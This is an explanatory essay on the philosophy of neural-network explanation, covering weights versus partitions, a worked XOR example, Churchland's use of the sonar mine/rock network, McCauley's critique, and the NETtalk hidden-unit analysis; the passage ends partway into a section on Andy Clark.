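# Can a trained neural network be explained by its weights alone?

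## What it would mean to explain a network by its weights

An artificial neural network consists of simple, connected calculating units that together turn a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Such networks recognise faces, play Go and write text, but no programmer wrote down the steps for doing so. Instead, a training procedure adjusted the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the network produced the right outputs. After training, the weights are a fixed list of numbers. For a given architecture (which units there are, and which of them connect), they determine what the network does with any input. Since the late 1980s philosophers, and later neuroscientists and computer scientists, have disagreed about whether the weights also explain what the network does. Some hold that they do, and that talk of symbols and rules is then unnecessary. Others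 look for the explanation in the activity of groups of units, in rules, or in the training.

### Units, weights and training

Each unit has a number called its activation. Input units get theirs from outside the network, for example from the brightness of one pixel. Every other unit computes its activation by multiplying the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adding up the products and applying a simple function to the sum. In the oldest version, that function is a threshold, so the unit fires (takes the value 1) if the sum exceeds a set number and otherwise stays at 0. A negative weight means that activity in the sending unit lowers the receiving unit's sum. Many networks replace the threshold with a bias, which is the same number with its sign reversed. A unit with a threshold of 0.5, for example, would instead add a bias of −0.5 to its sum and compare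 the result with 0. The word "parameters" covers the weights and the thresholds or biases.

A network's units usually form layers, with hidden units between the input and output units. The designer chooses how many hidden units there are but not what each will do. All the units calculate nearly the same function, so what a network can do must depend mainly on its weights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out.

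A network's weights are fixed after training, while its activations change with every input. Two abstract spaces illustrate this difference. Weight space has one axis for each weight (and, in practice, one for each threshold or bias), so a trained network is a single point in it. Activation space has one axis for each hidden unit, so each input produces a point and a thousand inputs produce a cloud of points.

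Training moves the network through weight space from a random starting point. The procedure runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. For example, a network with a single weight w might output w times its input, and the desired output for an input of 1 might be 1. If w starts at 0.2, the squared error is 0.64 and its slope with respect to w is −1.6. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 0.16 to 0.36, and the error falls to about 0.41. Gradient descent repeats this step for all the parameters at once. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the list of parameters, L the error, ∇L its slope along every axis and η the step size. *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (Bickle,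 Mandik and Landreth, 2019) includes a drawing, adapted from the philosopher Paul Churchland, that shows training as a wandering path downhill through a space with one axis per weight and one more for the error.

### Nine numbers

As an example, a very small network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

No single threshold unit can compute XOR. Suppose a unit has weights w1 and w2 and threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t must be at least 0. It must fire when only one input is 1, so w1 and w2 must each exceed t. But then w1 + w2 exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1986 chapter on how to train hidden units, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams describe a general limitation of networks without hidden units, which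 have no internal representation and map similar inputs to similar outputs. XOR requires the same output for (1, 1) and (0, 0), even though (0, 0) is the input least similar to (1, 1).

Two hidden units are enough. Unit h1 fires if x1 + x2 > 0.5, h2 fires if x1 + x2 > 1.5, and the output fires if h1 − h2 > 0.5.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
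| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One way to describe this network is to list its parameters, two weights and a threshold for each unit: 1, 1, 0.5; 1, 1, 1.5; 1, −1, 0.5. Together with the wiring diagram, these nine numbers specify the network completely. Another way is to say that h1 stands for "at least one", that h2 stands for "both", and that the output fires when at least one input is on but not both. A third is to write the logical formula "x1 or x2, and not (x1 and x2)", which leaves out the hidden units.

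The description in terms of "at least one" and "both" can be pictured in activation space. The four inputs produce only three points there, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give h1 = 1, h2 = 0. The output unit in effect draws a line that separates that point from the other two. A division of the space into regions that the network treats differently is called a partition.

One way to check the labels is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part to see whether the behaviour depends on it. If h2 is held at 0, the output fires for (1, 1) too, so the network computes an ordinary "or". If h1 is held at 0, the output never fires. Both units therefore matter, but the second result doesn't establish h1's role, because removing an always-on unit that only gave the output something to subtract from would have the same effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) caution more generally, in *Mechanistic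 Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, that an ablation can establish that a component is causally relevant without establishing what its role is. In larger networks, components downstream of the ablated part may also partly compensate for its loss, in which case the measured effect reflects their response as well as the missing part.

### Three claims about weights

People arguing about whether weights explain a network can easily confuse three different claims. The first is that the weights determine the network's behaviour, which nobody disputes. The last column of the table follows by arithmetic from the nine numbers, and the behaviour of a network with billions of parameters follows from its weights in the same way. Simon and colleagues stress that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in such systems. They attribute the difficulty of developing a theory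 to the systems' complexity rather than to any difficulty in observing them.

A different claim is that an investigator can discover an explanation from the weights. This nearly works for the small network. Anyone who sees two units with the same incoming weights and thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 can guess that they count active inputs. But the labels "at least one" and "both" also depend on each input being either 0 or 1, which is not given by the nine numbers. If inputs could be 0.3, two of them would add up to 0.6 and make h1 fire with neither input fully on. For large networks, it is an empirical question how much an investigator can learn from the weights and how much they must learn elsewhere about the inputs and the activations those inputs produce.

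The boldest claim is that stating the weights is itself an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, grant this in a minimal form. They write that every network has a "straightforward explanation" of each of its outputs, which is a complete trace of the calculation. For the input (1, 1), the inputs add up to 2. Because 2 exceeds both 0.5 and 1.5, h1 and h2 are both 1. Then 1 − 1 is 0, which does not exceed 0.5, so the output is 0. This trace is a formal proof that the network gives 0 for this input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still think such traces are usually poor explanations, neither concise nor illuminating. That is a weak objection to a trace involving nine numbers, which is short enough to follow, but a stronger one when there are millions. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural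 network?*, wrote that researchers have the full set of weights and elementary operations for networks that classify images or play Go, but that nobody they knew felt they understood how the processing works.

### What people ask of an explanation

Showing that a network's weights explain its behaviour, and not just that they determine it, requires a view of what an explanation is. An explanation must at least answer a "why" question, so that someone who has it can see why the event was to be expected. Philosophers of science commonly add two further demands, and meeting one makes it harder to meet the other.

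James Woodward's interventionist theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, requires that an explanation let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. The nine numbers meet this requirement very well. We can use them to calculate that two inputs of 0.3 would make the output fire and two inputs of 0.8 would not, or what would happen if a threshold were raised to 3. The logical rule covers only four inputs. Some of Woodward's critics object that his theory therefore seems to make the lowest level of detail the best explanation every time.

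Michael Strevens instead requires an explanation to keep only what makes a difference. His account starts from the full set of causal influences on an event and removes or weakens every premise that the event does not need. An explanation of why a window broke, for example, would leave out the exact path of each splinter. Applied to the network with its six connection weights held fixed, the same procedure removes the exact thresholds. The first hidden unit and the output unit each work equally well with any threshold from 0 up to but not including 1, and the second hidden unit with any from 1 up to but not including 2. The explanation therefore picks out a region of weight space rather than a point, and the easiest way to describe that region is to say that h1 fires when at least one input is on and h2 only when both are.

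Strevens limits how far the weakening can go, because he does not allow an explanation to lump together causes that work in very different ways. Another network for the same task has one hidden unit that fires for x1 without x2, a second that fires for x2 without x1, and an output that fires if either does. The logical rule fits both networks equally well, although the steps inside them differ. If Strevens's restriction were applied to networks, the weakening would stop at "at least one" and "both", one stage short of the rule.

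The neuroscientist David Marr gave a standard vocabulary for these differences in 1982. He separated three levels for studying an information-processing system: the task it performs and why that task is appropriate, the algorithm and representations it uses, and their implementation in a physical medium. For the small network, the task is to pick out the cases in which exactly one input is on. Its algorithm checks whether at least one input is on, checks whether both are, and subtracts the second result from the first. The nine numbers, and the machine that multiplies and adds them, belong to the implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also place the weights of large networks at this level, and remark that we formally know essentially everything about it, while the other two levels remain to be discovered.

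### Where the explanation might lie

The best case for explaining a network by its weights alone comes from an argument about reduction in biology. In a 1999 paper, Elliott Sober held that lower-level detail never spoils an explanation; at worst, it explains too much. He added that the lower level produces what happens above it, and that physics is causally complete in a way that the higher sciences are not. In a network, the multiplications and additions produce the output without any contribution from the label "both". Paul Churchland drew on this kind of network when he described a scientific theory as a partition of activation space that a pattern of weights produces. Philosophers still take up his programme. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), an essay on the Blog of the APA, credits him with accounts of learning, categorisation, explanation and theory change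 that all grow from that starting point.

Sober's example shows where the argument is weak. He held that the particular carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. But smoking makes a difference to most cases of lung cancer, while any one carcinogen makes a difference to only some. A threshold of exactly 1.5 is like a single carcinogen, because it also makes a difference to only some of the cases it is meant to explain.

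Those who want an intermediate description, below symbols and above single weights, start from this weakness. Once the values of h1 and h2 are known, the output no longer depends on which of the two inputs was on, so a coarser variable has made a finer one irrelevant. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that takes trained networks apart, look for such variables on a large scale. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field's aim as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, in terms of features (properties of the input that some part of the network responds to) and circuits (sets of features linked by weights). *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) gives a modest reason to expect success, which is that some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activity values ought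 to exist, though it may not be satisfying. A shorter description isn't necessarily easier to understand, just as a zip file is no easier to understand than the longer document inside it.

Hu and colleagues add evidence that the higher level is sometimes more stable, since researchers have found algorithms that stay much the same during training while the components that carry them out change. They also warn against choosing the level in advance, and treat whether neurons, features, circuits or whole populations of units explain a given behaviour as a hypothesis to test. The whole approach also rests on a broader assumption, that humans can understand what matters in a network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and state it as a conjecture without arguing that it is true.

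The case for a symbolic explanation is easy to see in the small network, where an engineer would call h1 an OR gate and h2 an AND gate. Connectionism was the movement in cognitive science that hoped to explain intelligence with neural networks, and its members disagreed about cases like this. Implementational connectionists held that a network that does logic or language is a symbol processor when described more abstractly. Radical connectionists wanted to drop symbol processing. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument for symbols in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system that builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rules would account for this, whereas training can produce a network that handles one sentence and fails on the other. Critics replied that a programmer can write a symbolic system with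 the same defect. If so, symbols alone do not explain the regularity either, and an explanation must also include the rules the system follows.

Finally, Lillicrap and Kording look for an explanation in how the network was made. The architecture, objective and learning rule fit into a few pages of code, while the trained weights number in the millions. Simon and colleagues are now working toward a mathematical theory of training along these lines, which would also describe the final weights, but only in outline. They compare a complete description to a map at the full resolution of the world, which would be as big as the world and of little use.

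## The sonar network behind Churchland's account of theories

Paul Churchland based his account of scientific theories on a handful of small neural networks. One that he described at length distinguishes mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. R. Paul Gorman, of the Allied-Signal Aerospace Technology Center, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski published it in 1988. Churchland discussed it in the essay *On the Nature of Theories* and the book *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, both from 1989, and used it to develop an account of knowledge in which sentences play no part. He wrote in the book that a person's theory of the world is a set of connection weights, and readers have often taken this to be his view, but elsewhere in the book he explained people's behaviour by something other than those weights.

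### Telling mines from rocks

The echoes are still available as a public data set, and the accompanying notes, ibiblio's *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, describe how Gorman and Sejnowski used them. The "mine" was a metal cylinder, and the rock had roughly the same shape. The sonar signal was a chirp that rose in frequency. Gorman and Sejnowski turned each echo into 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the energy in one frequency band over a set period. The periods for higher frequencies came later because the chirp reached those frequencies later. They had 111 echoes from the cylinder, taken over a 90-degree range of angles, and 97 from rocks, taken over 180 degrees. Always answering "mine" would therefore have been right 53% of the time.

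The network had 60 input units, one for each number, and two output units, one for the cylinder and one for the rock. Gorman and Sejnowski tried it with no hidden units and with a single layer of 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24. The version with 12 has 60 × 12 + 12 × 2 = 744 weights, not counting biases. They started the weights at random values between −0.3 and 0.3 and ran through the training echoes 300 times. After each error they adjusted the weights by back-propagation, a form of gradient descent that works backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error.

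They ran two series of experiments. In one, they split the 208 echoes at random into 13 groups of 16, trained on 12 groups and tested on the thirteenth, and repeated this until every group had been the test set. Some splits gave poor results, presumably because the test group held echoes from angles that were scarce in the training set. In the other series, they sorted the echoes into clusters of similar ones and divided each cluster between a training set of 104 and a test set of 104. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

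| Hidden units | Random split, trained echoes | Random split, new echoes | Balanced split, trained echoes | Balanced split, new echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 96.5 | 81.9 | 96.2 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 98.1 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 99.7 | 83.5 | 99.4 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 99.8 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 89.2 |

Adding two hidden units raises the network's score on new echoes in the balanced series from 73.1% to 85.7%. The number of weights rises only from 120 to 124, so the improvement comes from the changed wiring rather than the added weights.

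A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new echo the label of the most similar stored echo, was 82.7% accurate on the same data, about the same as the networks on random splits. Three trained people, each tested on 100 of the echoes, classified between 88% and 97% correctly, though they may have heard things in the raw signal that the 60 numbers leave out.

### From echoes to understanding

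Churchland's account begins with the training of a sonar network with 12 hidden units. As training changes the network's position in its 744-dimensional weight space, the points that the echoes produce in its 12-dimensional activation space also move, until most mine echoes lie on one side of a boundary and most rock echoes on the other. Churchland locates the network's concepts in this partition.

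Within their region, typical mine echoes produce similar patterns of activation. Churchland calls the characteristic pattern a prototype, a word he took from psychologists' work on how people represent concepts. Faint or unusual echoes produce patterns at varying distances from the prototype in activation space, and the more an echo resembles a typical one, the closer its pattern is.

For example, suppose a network with two hidden units has its mine prototype at (0.8, 0.2) and its rock prototype at (0.2, 0.8). A new echo at (0.7, 0.4) is about 0.22 from the mine prototype and 0.64 from the rock prototype, so it counts as a fairly typical mine.

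Churchland extends the model to most human knowledge, including practical, moral and philosophical knowledge, according to *Brainwork* (McCauley, 1993), a review of the book by a philosopher at Emory University. A theory in his sense need not be scientific or even conscious. For Churchland, to understand why something happens is to activate the right prototype, and he calls explanatory understanding, categorisation and perceptual recognition "essentially the same kind of computational achievement". In McCauley's example, biologists recognise some squiggles under a microscope as mitochondrial DNA and at once understand why these structures play no central role in meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Understanding often comes all at once in this way, which supports the model.

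An explanation can also be good or bad. Churchland says that in a good one, the activated prototype is rich in information, responds to unambiguous input, is the best of those available and belongs to a unified whole. He states these standards without mentioning logical deduction.

The sonar network supports the partition well, since a network that answers correctly must have separated the two kinds of echo somewhere before the output. It supports the prototypes less well, because an output unit adds up weighted activations rather than measuring distances to a prototype. In the invented network, for example, the mine unit might respond to the difference between the two hidden activations. An echo at (1, 0) would then excite it more (1 − 0 = 1) than the prototype would (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6), though this echo is less typical than the one at (0.7, 0.4). The prototype summarizes where echoes of one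 kind tend to fall, perhaps very well, but the later units don't use it.

No one can tell from the weights alone where the typical mine echo lies inside its region. The weights into the output units fix the boundary, but the typical echo's position also depends on what mine echoes are like. To find it, an investigator has to run echoes through the network and record the activations. The names of the regions don't come from the weights either, but from the labels that Gorman and Sejnowski attached to the training data.

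Churchland also used networks to argue that scientists have a reason beyond taste to prefer simple, unified explanations. A network with too many hidden units, he argued, can handle its training examples with a series of ad hoc solutions and never find one that carries over to new cases. The sonar results give this little support. Going from 12 hidden units to 24 lowers the score on new echoes by 1.2 points in the balanced series and 0.2 in the random one. Both drops are smaller than the variation between runs, and the network with 24 units still does better than those with two or three.

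### A point in weight space, or a partition?

In *On the Nature of Theories*, Churchland tentatively suggests that a person's overall theory of the world is a specific point in that person's synaptic weight space. Synapses are the junctions between nerve cells, and their strengths correspond to a network's weights. He adds that such a point partitions activation space in a useful way.

Churchland explains why he did not identify the theory with the partition instead. Two networks with nearly the same partition may have quite different weights, so they may respond differently to unfamiliar inputs and learn differently from them. In a passage that McCauley quotes, Churchland grants that knowing the partitions may be enough for accurate short-term prediction. But it is not enough to predict or explain how the partitions will change with experience, whereas knowledge of the weights, he writes,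 "is sufficient for this task". He wanted a theory of conceptual change, so he needed a level below concepts from which both old and new concepts could be made.

"Sufficient" is too strong, because predicting how a network will change requires the learning rule and the examples still to come as well as the weights. In the one-weight example of training, the weight rose from 0.2 to 0.36, but it would have fallen to 0.16 if the desired output had been 0 instead of 1. Churchland may have taken the rule and the examples for granted, since he mentions "time and cruel experience" in the same passage. A weaker version of his point still holds. If two networks had the same partition, learning rule and future examples, we could tell which would learn faster only from their weights.

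Later in the book, Churchland gives the opposite answer to a different question, why people behave alike. He argues that they react to the world in similar ways because their activation spaces are similarly partitioned, not because their weights match synapse by synapse. Here he calls the partition the closest neural counterpart of "our conceptual framework". McCauley reads this as a concession that the weights are not quite enough, and concludes that explanations of behaviour are usually best given in terms of partitions.

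The sonar experiments show why Churchland had to say this. Gorman and Sejnowski averaged their balanced results over ten runs for each size of network, each run starting from random weights, so the version with 12 hidden units ended up with ten different sets of weights. If two networks each classify about 90% of a set of echoes correctly, they must agree on at least about 80% of the set. A list of one network's weights explains its answers in the thin sense that we can calculate them in full from the weights, but it doesn't explain why another network with different weights gave mostly the same answers.

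Conceptual change also poses a difficulty, although Churchland thought the weights had the advantage there. Many changes of theory are abrupt, while training changes weights a little at a time. He considers several explanations, including that synapses can sometimes change quickly and that small changes in weights can produce large changes in a partition. But for most scientific revolutions he prefers what he calls conceptual redeployment, in which a scientist applies an existing framework to a new subject. When Christiaan Huygens proposed that light is a wave, he applied to light the prototypes he already had for waves such as sound. According to Churchland, the difference lay in the context Huygens supplied, which caused the same sort of input to activate a different region.

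If so, Huygens could have reached the idea through activation and context, without any change in his weights. The weights would have changed afterwards, as he worked with the idea. They therefore explain less of conceptual change than the earlier passage suggested. McCauley complains that Churchland describes what redeployment achieves but never says how a brain does it, in particular how it tells the object it is trying to understand from the context that is supposed to help.

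By *Plato's Camera* (2012), Churchland had come to emphasize the partition over the weights. He describes a conceptual framework as a "sculpted activation space", a map in which the distances between prototypes mirror the structure of some part of the world. The weights shape the map, and slow learning still consists in changing them, but the map is what represents the world. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had meanwhile pressed him on how two people with different brains could share a concept. The map offers an answer because it can be the same in two brains whose weights differ.

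Churchland therefore held that weights embody what a person knows and that they explain how concepts change through learning. He did not hold that citing the weights is the best explanation of what a person does, but critics have attributed similar views to him. In 1999 the philosophers Ian Gold and Daniel Stoljar interpreted the Churchlands (Paul and his wife Patricia, also a philosopher) as supporting a "radical neuron doctrine", roughly the view that neurobiology alone will explain the mind. John Sutton replied in *The Churchlands' Neuron Doctrine* that this interpretation is implausible, because their models of learning and memory rely on representations throughout and describe the brain at a decidedly abstract level. Sutton is right about the models, though a reader who stopped at the sentence about a point in weight space could understandably miss this.

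### The case against sentences

Churchland was much firmer about what explanations should leave out. He expected neuroscience to replace folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires, and with it the idea that thinking consists of operations on sentences. The position is called eliminative materialism. The part of his argument that depends on networks goes roughly like this:

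1. A trained network holds what it has learned in its weights, and contains no list of sentences or rules.
2. It gets from input to output by arithmetic, and at no step does it look up a sentence or draw an inference.
3. Brains resemble such networks in the respects that matter.
4. Sentences and rules explain a system's behaviour only if the system contains them and operates on them.

It would follow that sentences and rules do not explain human behaviour.

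The sonar network plainly contains no list of rules. Gorman and Sejnowski put none in, and 744 numbers that all contribute to every answer do not look like a list. But the example favours Churchland, because few people would have expected a listener to recognise a rock by reciting rules. Those who believe in mental sentences rest their case mainly on language and reasoning. Churchland can answer that sentences account for only a small part of what we know, and that infants and animals know a great deal without any. This is a good reason to doubt that all knowledge takes the form of sentences, but it leaves open whether the knowledge that seems to take that form really does.

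The claim about arithmetic is also true, but a higher-level description of a machine may need symbols even if the lowest-level one doesn't. An engineer could describe every transistor switching on and off in a computer running a symbolic logic program without mentioning a proposition, even though the program manipulates propositions. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested that networks might implement symbolic systems in this way. McCauley, who sides with Churchland here, replies that treating networks as mere implementation is unlikely to bring out their advantages. For instance, they keep working after minor damage and recall things without searching a list. These advantages are real, but they show only that a certain kind of hardware is good, which someone who believes in symbols can accept.

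Whether brains resemble such networks was an open question in 1989, and Churchland discusses the doubts more than once. McCauley observes that most neuroscientists work at a much lower level than these models, on the mechanisms within and between cells. Much of the evidence that the models resemble people came from experimental psychology, which is awkward for an argument meant to make psychology's categories dispensable.

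The argument depends mostly on the demand that sentences and rules be present in the system before they can explain anything. The demand seems sensible, but Churchland's own explanation of why people behave alike appeals to partitions, which are not further parts of the brain alongside the synapses. He accepts partitions because they capture what differently wired brains have in common. By that standard, a rule could also qualify if many differently wired networks followed it. Churchland could reject the rule only by showing that it fits the networks' behaviour worse than the partition does, or that it does not describe the steps inside them. Both are questions about particular networks, and the sonar results do not address either, because a percentage of correct answers does not show whether a short rule would have predicted the same answers.

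Even if the argument succeeded and no rule explained what the sonar network does, it wouldn't follow that the weights explain it. The partition, the prototypes, and descriptions of what single hidden units respond to would remain as possible explanations. Gorman and Sejnowski looked for such descriptions in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*.

### Do theories at different levels compete?

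Churchland also criticized folk psychology on grounds that do not depend on networks. He argued that it explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness, has been stagnant for a very long time, and connects poorly with the rest of science. He thought such a theory should be discarded, as chemists discarded phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things released. The comparison assumes that neuroscience can replace psychology as the oxygen theory replaced the phlogiston theory. McCauley denies this in *Explanatory Pluralism And The Co-Evolution Of Theories In Science* (1996).

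The Churchlands had placed relations between theories on a single scale. At one end, a new theory reproduces the main principles of an old one closely enough to explain why the old one worked, as relativity does for Newton's mechanics. At the other end, the two have so little in common that scientists drop the old theory altogether. Patricia Churchland thought scientists might drop even psychologists' concept of remembering, as they had dropped impetus, the force that medieval physicists believed kept a thrown stone moving.

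McCauley objects that the scale conflates two different situations. Phlogiston, impetus and caloric fluid were replaced by later theories about the same things at the same level of analysis, while psychology and neuroscience coexist at neighbouring levels. When one theory succeeds another at the same level, any correction means that the older one was wrong to some degree. Between levels, the higher theory is often only less detailed, and in some cases its results are exactly right because it captures the combined effect of every lower-level variable that matters. It can also be far easier to use. Solving a simple gas problem from the statistics of the molecules takes vastly more effort than using the classical gas laws.

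McCauley's evidence is historical. He finds no case in which a lower-level theory eliminated, on a large scale, a well-established higher-level science with its own methods, journals and university departments. He also argues that a poor fit between levels doesn't count against the higher one. He quotes the philosopher William Wimsatt, who held that the harder the translation becomes, the more irreplaceable the upper-level theory is. By this reasoning, the difficulty of finding "mine" and "rock" among the sonar network's 744 weights is a reason to keep describing the network in terms of partitions.

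McCauley adds that a higher-level science is most useful to a lower one when it has some independence. For example, psychologists had discovered that some people have a short-term memory deficit for verbal material only, and that different kinds of interference affect different parts of working memory. Neuroscientists can test their models against findings like these because psychologists reached them without using those models.

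The historical argument is a stronger defence of scientific psychology than of folk psychology, which has no journals or departments. McCauley recognizes this and agrees that much of folk psychology may eventually be abandoned. But he points out that social psychologists still use the concepts of belief and desire in serious theories, such as cognitive dissonance theory, and he expects change to come gradually and mainly from within psychology. He also thinks the Churchlands had already moved some way towards his position. In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) held that levels of analysis are not independent in connectionist models, and Churchland had written earlier that psychology and neuroscience should each be open to correction by the other.

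The Churchlands answered McCauley in a piece listed by Philosophie.ch as *McCauley's Demand for a Co-Level Competitor* (1996). As the title indicates, the dispute is about whether only a theory at the same level can displace folk psychology. Paul Churchland's prototype account is such a theory, since it covers psychological matters (recognising, understanding and learning) and does so without sentences. If it proved to be the better theory, it would replace folk psychology in the way McCauley allows, even though its ideas came from neuroscience. Churchland had written in 1993 that some more penetrating framework could still displace the everyday categories, whether the outcome was reduction or elimination.

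This is a fair answer, but it works only for a theory of prototypes and partitions. An account of the mind that listed synaptic weights would be at a lower level than psychology, and by McCauley's argument it would not replace psychology. To compete with explanations in terms of beliefs, Churchland has to explain behaviour with something more general than weights.

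## NETtalk and the analysis of its hidden units

A year before the sonar experiments appeared, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg published NETtalk, a larger network that learned to pronounce English. They trained it several times, starting from different random weights, and compared the trained networks' hidden activity as well as their scores. This gave philosophers a real case in which the weights differed between the networks while something at a higher level stayed much the same.

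### Pronouncing a letter in context

English spelling follows rules, but with many exceptions. For example, "brave" and "gave" have a long a, but "have" does not. DECtalk, a commercial speech program of the time, looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied rules to the rest. NETtalk has no such table or rules. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained it to output the sound of the middle letter in a seven-letter window, using the three letters on either side as context. The text moves through the window one letter at a time.

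Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. The 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units stand for features of speech, such as the position of the tongue, and five for stress and syllable boundaries. A separate step picks the phoneme (a distinct speech sound) whose list of features best matches the output. The 309 units have 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320 connections. Adding one threshold per unit gives 18,629 parameters, which the literature usually calls weights.

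A network with 120 hidden units learned to give 98% of the phonemes in the 1,000 most common English words correctly, while one with no hidden units levelled off at 82%. Without further training, the larger network got 77% of the phonemes right in a dictionary of 20,012 words, and five training passes through the dictionary raised this to 90%. A later version got 90% of the phonemes in new words right, but only 49% of the whole words.

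Sejnowski and Rosenberg also damaged a trained network by adding a random amount to every weight. Amounts of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect, although the average size of a weight was only about 0.8. They estimated that each weight needs no more than 16 possible values. Most of the digits in a printout of the weights to six decimal places would therefore make no difference to the pronunciation.

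### Grouping 79 patterns of activity

Sejnowski and Rosenberg had every weight in NETtalk, but this did not tell them how the network worked. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, notes that researchers could often work out what the hidden units of small networks did by inspecting weights and activations directly, but that this becomes difficult or impossible in larger networks. Labelling NETtalk's hidden units one by one also explained little. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once, and about a fifth of the 80 units were strongly active for any given input.

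They turned to groups of units instead, using a network with 80 hidden units that got 95% of the phonemes in the 1,000 common words right. The analysis had four steps:

1. Choose a letter-to-sound pair, such as c pronounced as k.
2. Present the training words that contain this pair, with the letter in the middle of the window, and average the activation of each hidden unit.
3. Do the same for all 79 pairs in the training words. The result is 79 lists of 80 numbers, or 79 points in activation space.
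4. Join the two closest points into a group, then the next closest points or groups, and so on until everything belongs to one tree.

This last step is called hierarchical cluster analysis. Suppose there were only two hidden units, and the averages were (0.9, 0.1) for the a in "bat", (0.8, 0.2) for the e in "bet", (0.1, 0.9) for p and (0.2, 0.7) for b. The two vowels are 0.14 apart, so they join first. The two consonants, 0.22 apart, join next. The two groups join last, at a distance of 1.13 if we measure between their most distant members, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did.

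In the real tree, the main division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Within the vowels, pairs with the same letter were grouped together. The consonants were grouped more by sound, so p and b, which both involve closing the lips, were close together.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starts. The weights were completely different, and they could not find units in different networks that did the same job. The trees still had the same overall shape, differing in some details, mostly among the consonants. They gave no figure for how similar the trees were, though later work on colour networks measured such similarity.

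The division between vowels and consonants does not depend on the output features the designers chose. Rosenberg's later version has one output unit for each phoneme and no features, and its vowels and consonants still separated almost completely. The test was needed because three of the original output features are high, medium and low vowel height, which nearly all the vowels use and nearly all the consonants do not. Training could therefore have separated the vowels in the hidden layer simply because they needed similar outputs.

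Below the main division, however, Rosenberg's tree looks different. He averaged over phonemes instead of letter-to-sound pairs, and found the vowels arranged by where in the mouth a speaker makes them and the consonants by the letter that usually spells them. The two trees come from different versions of the network, so the change in averaging may not be the only reason they differ. But investigators must choose what to average over before they can draw a tree, and the weights and activations don't determine that choice.

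### Above the single cell

Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski used NETtalk in 1990 to argue against the view that thinking consists of operations on sentences. They stress that the network neither looks up rules when it pronounces a word nor forms new ones when it learns. They also admit that a trained network "does not leave an explanation of its travels through weight space" or a key to its code, so someone has to work out the code afterwards.

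Churchland and Sejnowski conclude from this that neuroscientists must theorise above the level of the single cell. Many neuroscientists, they thought, hoped that the workings of the brain would become obvious once someone had recorded the shape, physiology and connections of every neuron. Researchers had the equivalent of such a record for NETtalk from the start, but they found the order only when they looked at groups of units. Churchland and Sejnowski envisage a chain of explanations, rather than one that goes directly from synapses to thought. The properties of a brain system would be explained by those of its networks, the networks by their circuits, and so on down.

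Churchland and Sejnowski's view of levels also led them to reject Marr's claim that a researcher could study the task or the algorithm without knowing about the levels below. They argue that there are far too many possible algorithms to search without hints from the brain, and that knowledge of the brain may even change what we take the task to be. They also doubt that there are just three levels. The brain has structure at the scale of molecules, membranes, cells, circuits, maps and whole systems, and at each scale we can ask what task the structure performs and how.

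This argument is good on how to find a theory but weaker on what the finished theory must mention. A researcher may need to know about neurons to think of the right algorithm, but the algorithm may still be the same on different hardware. NETtalk gives Marr some support, because its clusters stayed the same when the weights were completely different. Churchland and Sejnowski themselves ask how the whole "equivalence class of networks" organised its knowledge, and the answer should leave out what is peculiar to each network.

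### Clark's reversal

The philosopher Andy Clark thought such analyses offered cognitive science a new order of explanation. He starts from the idea of a competence model, which *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (Clark, 1990) defines as a description of the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. It contains more than a list of inputs and correct outputs, but it doesn't specify a particular procedure. A competence model of English pronunciation might include the rule that c is soft before e, i and y and hard elsewhere. The model would be true of a program that compares the next letter with e, i and y in turn, and also of one that checks all three at once.

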